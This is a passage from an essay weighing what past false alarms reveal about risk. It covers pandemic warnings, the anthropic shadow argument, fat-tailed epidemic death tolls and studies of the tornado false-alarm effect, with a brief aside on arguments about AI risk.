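A list of failures can't show how often warnings fail, because it leaves out the successes. Given 100 warnings, a critic could find sixteen failures for an essay whether 20 or 80 of the warnings came true. Orent's 2014 argument against pandemic warnings had this weakness, since it omitted AIDS. Ridley included AIDS in his catalogue of exaggerated fears, though he called the alarm about it justified.

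Ridley's supporters can fairly reply that lists of successful warnings are just as selective. Many of those warnings were also too vague to be proved wrong. Someone who predicts a pandemic every year, without naming a virus or a date, will eventually be right.

WHO's list of international health emergencies is a better test because nobody compiled it to win an argument. Between 2009 and 2024 WHO declared eight: two each for Ebola and mpox, and one each for swine flu, polio, Zika and COVID-19. One of the eight killed more than a million people, a very different record from none in sixteen. With so few cases, the underlying share of emergencies that kill this many could be anything from under 1 per cent to 53 per cent. WHO also declares emergencies because countries need to coordinate their response, not because it expects millions of deaths.

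Some writers use failed predictions to dismiss fears that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. *The doomers were right*, a 2025 blog post by Algon33, summarizes their argument without endorsing it: people once feared that television would destroy reading and that coffee shops would destroy the social order, but the world thrived, so we should be very wary of anyone who wants to halt a new technology. According to the post, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to fears about coffee.

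Scott Alexander replied to the coffee argument in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argued that one false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. A long list of false alarms would be useful only if its author showed that they were more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this. He admits that people on his own side argue similarly when they cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander's reply rebuts a bad argument that AI is safe without showing that AI is dangerous.

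### Disasters that leave no survivors

The reply in Grist also pointed out that if one of the predicted apocalypses had happened, Ridley would not have been around to write about it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) explain in *Anthropic Shadow* that the worst disasters are missing from every record because people can only look back on a history they survived. They call this blind spot the "anthropic shadow".

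Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Half have a gigantic volcanic eruption, and on nine-tenths of those everybody dies. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of them, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9 per cent as the risk would be 5.5 times too low, because the true chance was 50 per cent. In general, the estimate is too low by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

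where P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that people survive it. As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this leaves out half the evidence, because long survival is itself a sign that the risk is low. If each age carried a 50 per cent chance of extinction, about one planet in 1,000 would last for ten ages. If the chance were 1 per cent, about 900 in 1,000 would. People on a planet that has lasted that long should therefore suspect that the risk is small. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel out for a long record, so the frequency of past disasters is a fair guide to the risk.

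The dispute is partly about what kind of sample we are. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns nothing about their diet from the fact that none has died of a heart attack. But if the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Ćirković and his co-authors treat humanity more like the first group. Thomas argues that we have the same evidence as a Martian who had watched Earth from a safe distance, and the Martian could reasonably conclude that the risk was low. Thomas's argument seems right to me only as far back as the record goes, because it needs a long record.

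Neither side's argument changes much for most of the warnings in this record. Nearly everyone survived the influenza of 1918, and the famines that Ehrlich predicted would still have left billions of people alive to record them. When Q is practically 1, so is the factor, and no correction is needed. The argument matters for asteroids and giant volcanoes, and perhaps for the very worst versions of nuclear winter, where the record is short. At 95 per cent confidence, the 77 years without a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb rule out only a constant yearly chance above about 4 per cent.

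### A few epidemics cause most of the deaths

Counting failed warnings gives each one equal weight, but epidemics differ greatly in size. Of the 72 epidemics Cirillo and Taleb listed, half killed fewer than about 76,000 people each, while the average death toll was 4.9 million. The Black Death, the plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the influenza of 1918 account for nearly three-quarters of all the deaths in the list. Someone who always predicted a typical epidemic would usually be about right, but would fail to predict the few epidemics that caused most of the deaths.

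Even 4.9 million probably understates the average death toll, because the worst possible epidemic may not have happened yet. A curve fitted directly to the data gives an infinite average, but no disease can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb stretched the scale so that the world's population was at infinity, fitted the curve on that scale and converted the result back. This raised the average to 7 million.

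The physicist Álvaro Corral doubts that the data can support such an extreme curve. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a multiplicative scale and always has a finite average. Simulated epidemics drawn from it looked just like the real ones in every test that Cirillo and Taleb had used. Their kind of curve fit as well as Corral's only for the 21 largest epidemics, which each killed more than about 350,000 people.

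This objection is statistically sound but not very reassuring. With tolls above the world's population excluded, Corral's fitted values give an average of about 11 million deaths and a median of about 73,000. Rare, very large epidemics account for most of the deaths under either curve.

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) studied how often such large epidemics occur. They collected records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For the 182 with a known duration and death toll, they calculated intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Again, the chance of an epidemic fell only slowly as its intensity rose. They then combined this pattern with the number of epidemics recorded in recent decades.

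| Intensity of the epidemic | Average interval at recent rates | Chance of at least one in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, from officially recorded deaths | 59 years | 82% |
| COVID-19, if restrictions had not reduced deaths | 209 years | 38% |
| Influenza of 1918–20 | 400 years | 22% |

The middle row assumes eight times as many deaths as officials had recorded. The widely quoted 38 per cent lifetime chance of another pandemic like COVID-19 comes from that row. WHO's later estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 fall between the figures in the first two rows.

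Marani's team left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and everything after 1945, so their curve describes a world without most of modern medicine. Their estimates of the average time between epidemics could therefore be too short. Their results also give Ridley some support. They estimate that an epidemic like the one in 1918 could be expected every 91 years on average at that time, but every 400 years today, because fewer epidemics now break out. But they expect new diseases to emerge more often as people disturb the environment, and if the rate tripled, the average interval would fall to 127 years.

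This evidence shows that some future epidemic will probably be very large, but it doesn't make any particular warning more likely to be true. It is irrelevant to warnings about mad cow disease or killer bees.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

In his column on COVID-19, Ridley blamed earlier false alarms for leaving the world underprepared. Tornado warnings are a good way to test whether false alarms have this effect, because American forecasters issue many warnings and about three in four are false.

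The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas. After the disastrous tornadoes of 2011, some forecasters concluded the same from experience. One in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 per cent of warnings had been false, had no doubt that false alarms had killed people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

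Death counts can't show whether the victims had ignored a warning, so other researchers asked people what they did when warned. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning. A county's real false-alarm rate helped predict whether people had taken shelter, but it didn't predict how common they believed false alarms to be. That is puzzling if people ignore warnings because they remember the false ones. Many also had their own definition of a false alarm, and some counted a tornado that missed their house as one.

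Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no such link between actual false-alarm rates and behaviour. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. But the average respondent lived in a county where nearly nine in ten warnings had been false, so there were few places with reliable warnings for comparison. Lim's team also cites a study in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service, so withholding a warning to protect a forecaster's reputation can also damage it.

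Getting vaccinated takes more effort than spending a few minutes in the basement during a tornado warning, and the evidence from influenza is just as mixed. It is hard to tell how the 1976 swine flu campaign affected trust in health officials. The following year Joseph Califano began a drive to vaccinate American children, and by the early 1980s more than 90 per cent of those starting school had their vaccinations. States enforced this through school entry rules, so the high rate doesn't prove that parents still trusted health officials.

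In France, about one adult in ten had an unfavourable view of vaccination in general in 2005, but nearly four in ten did in 2010, after the 2009 pandemic. The share of people over 65 who had a seasonal flu vaccine dropped from about 64 to 56 per cent in a year and kept falling. In the United States, which had also warned of a serious pandemic, seasonal vaccination rose slightly, from about 41 to 43 per cent of the population. The French government's handling of the vaccination campaign may have done more damage than the warning. It ordered too much vaccine and at first used special vaccination centres instead of family doctors.
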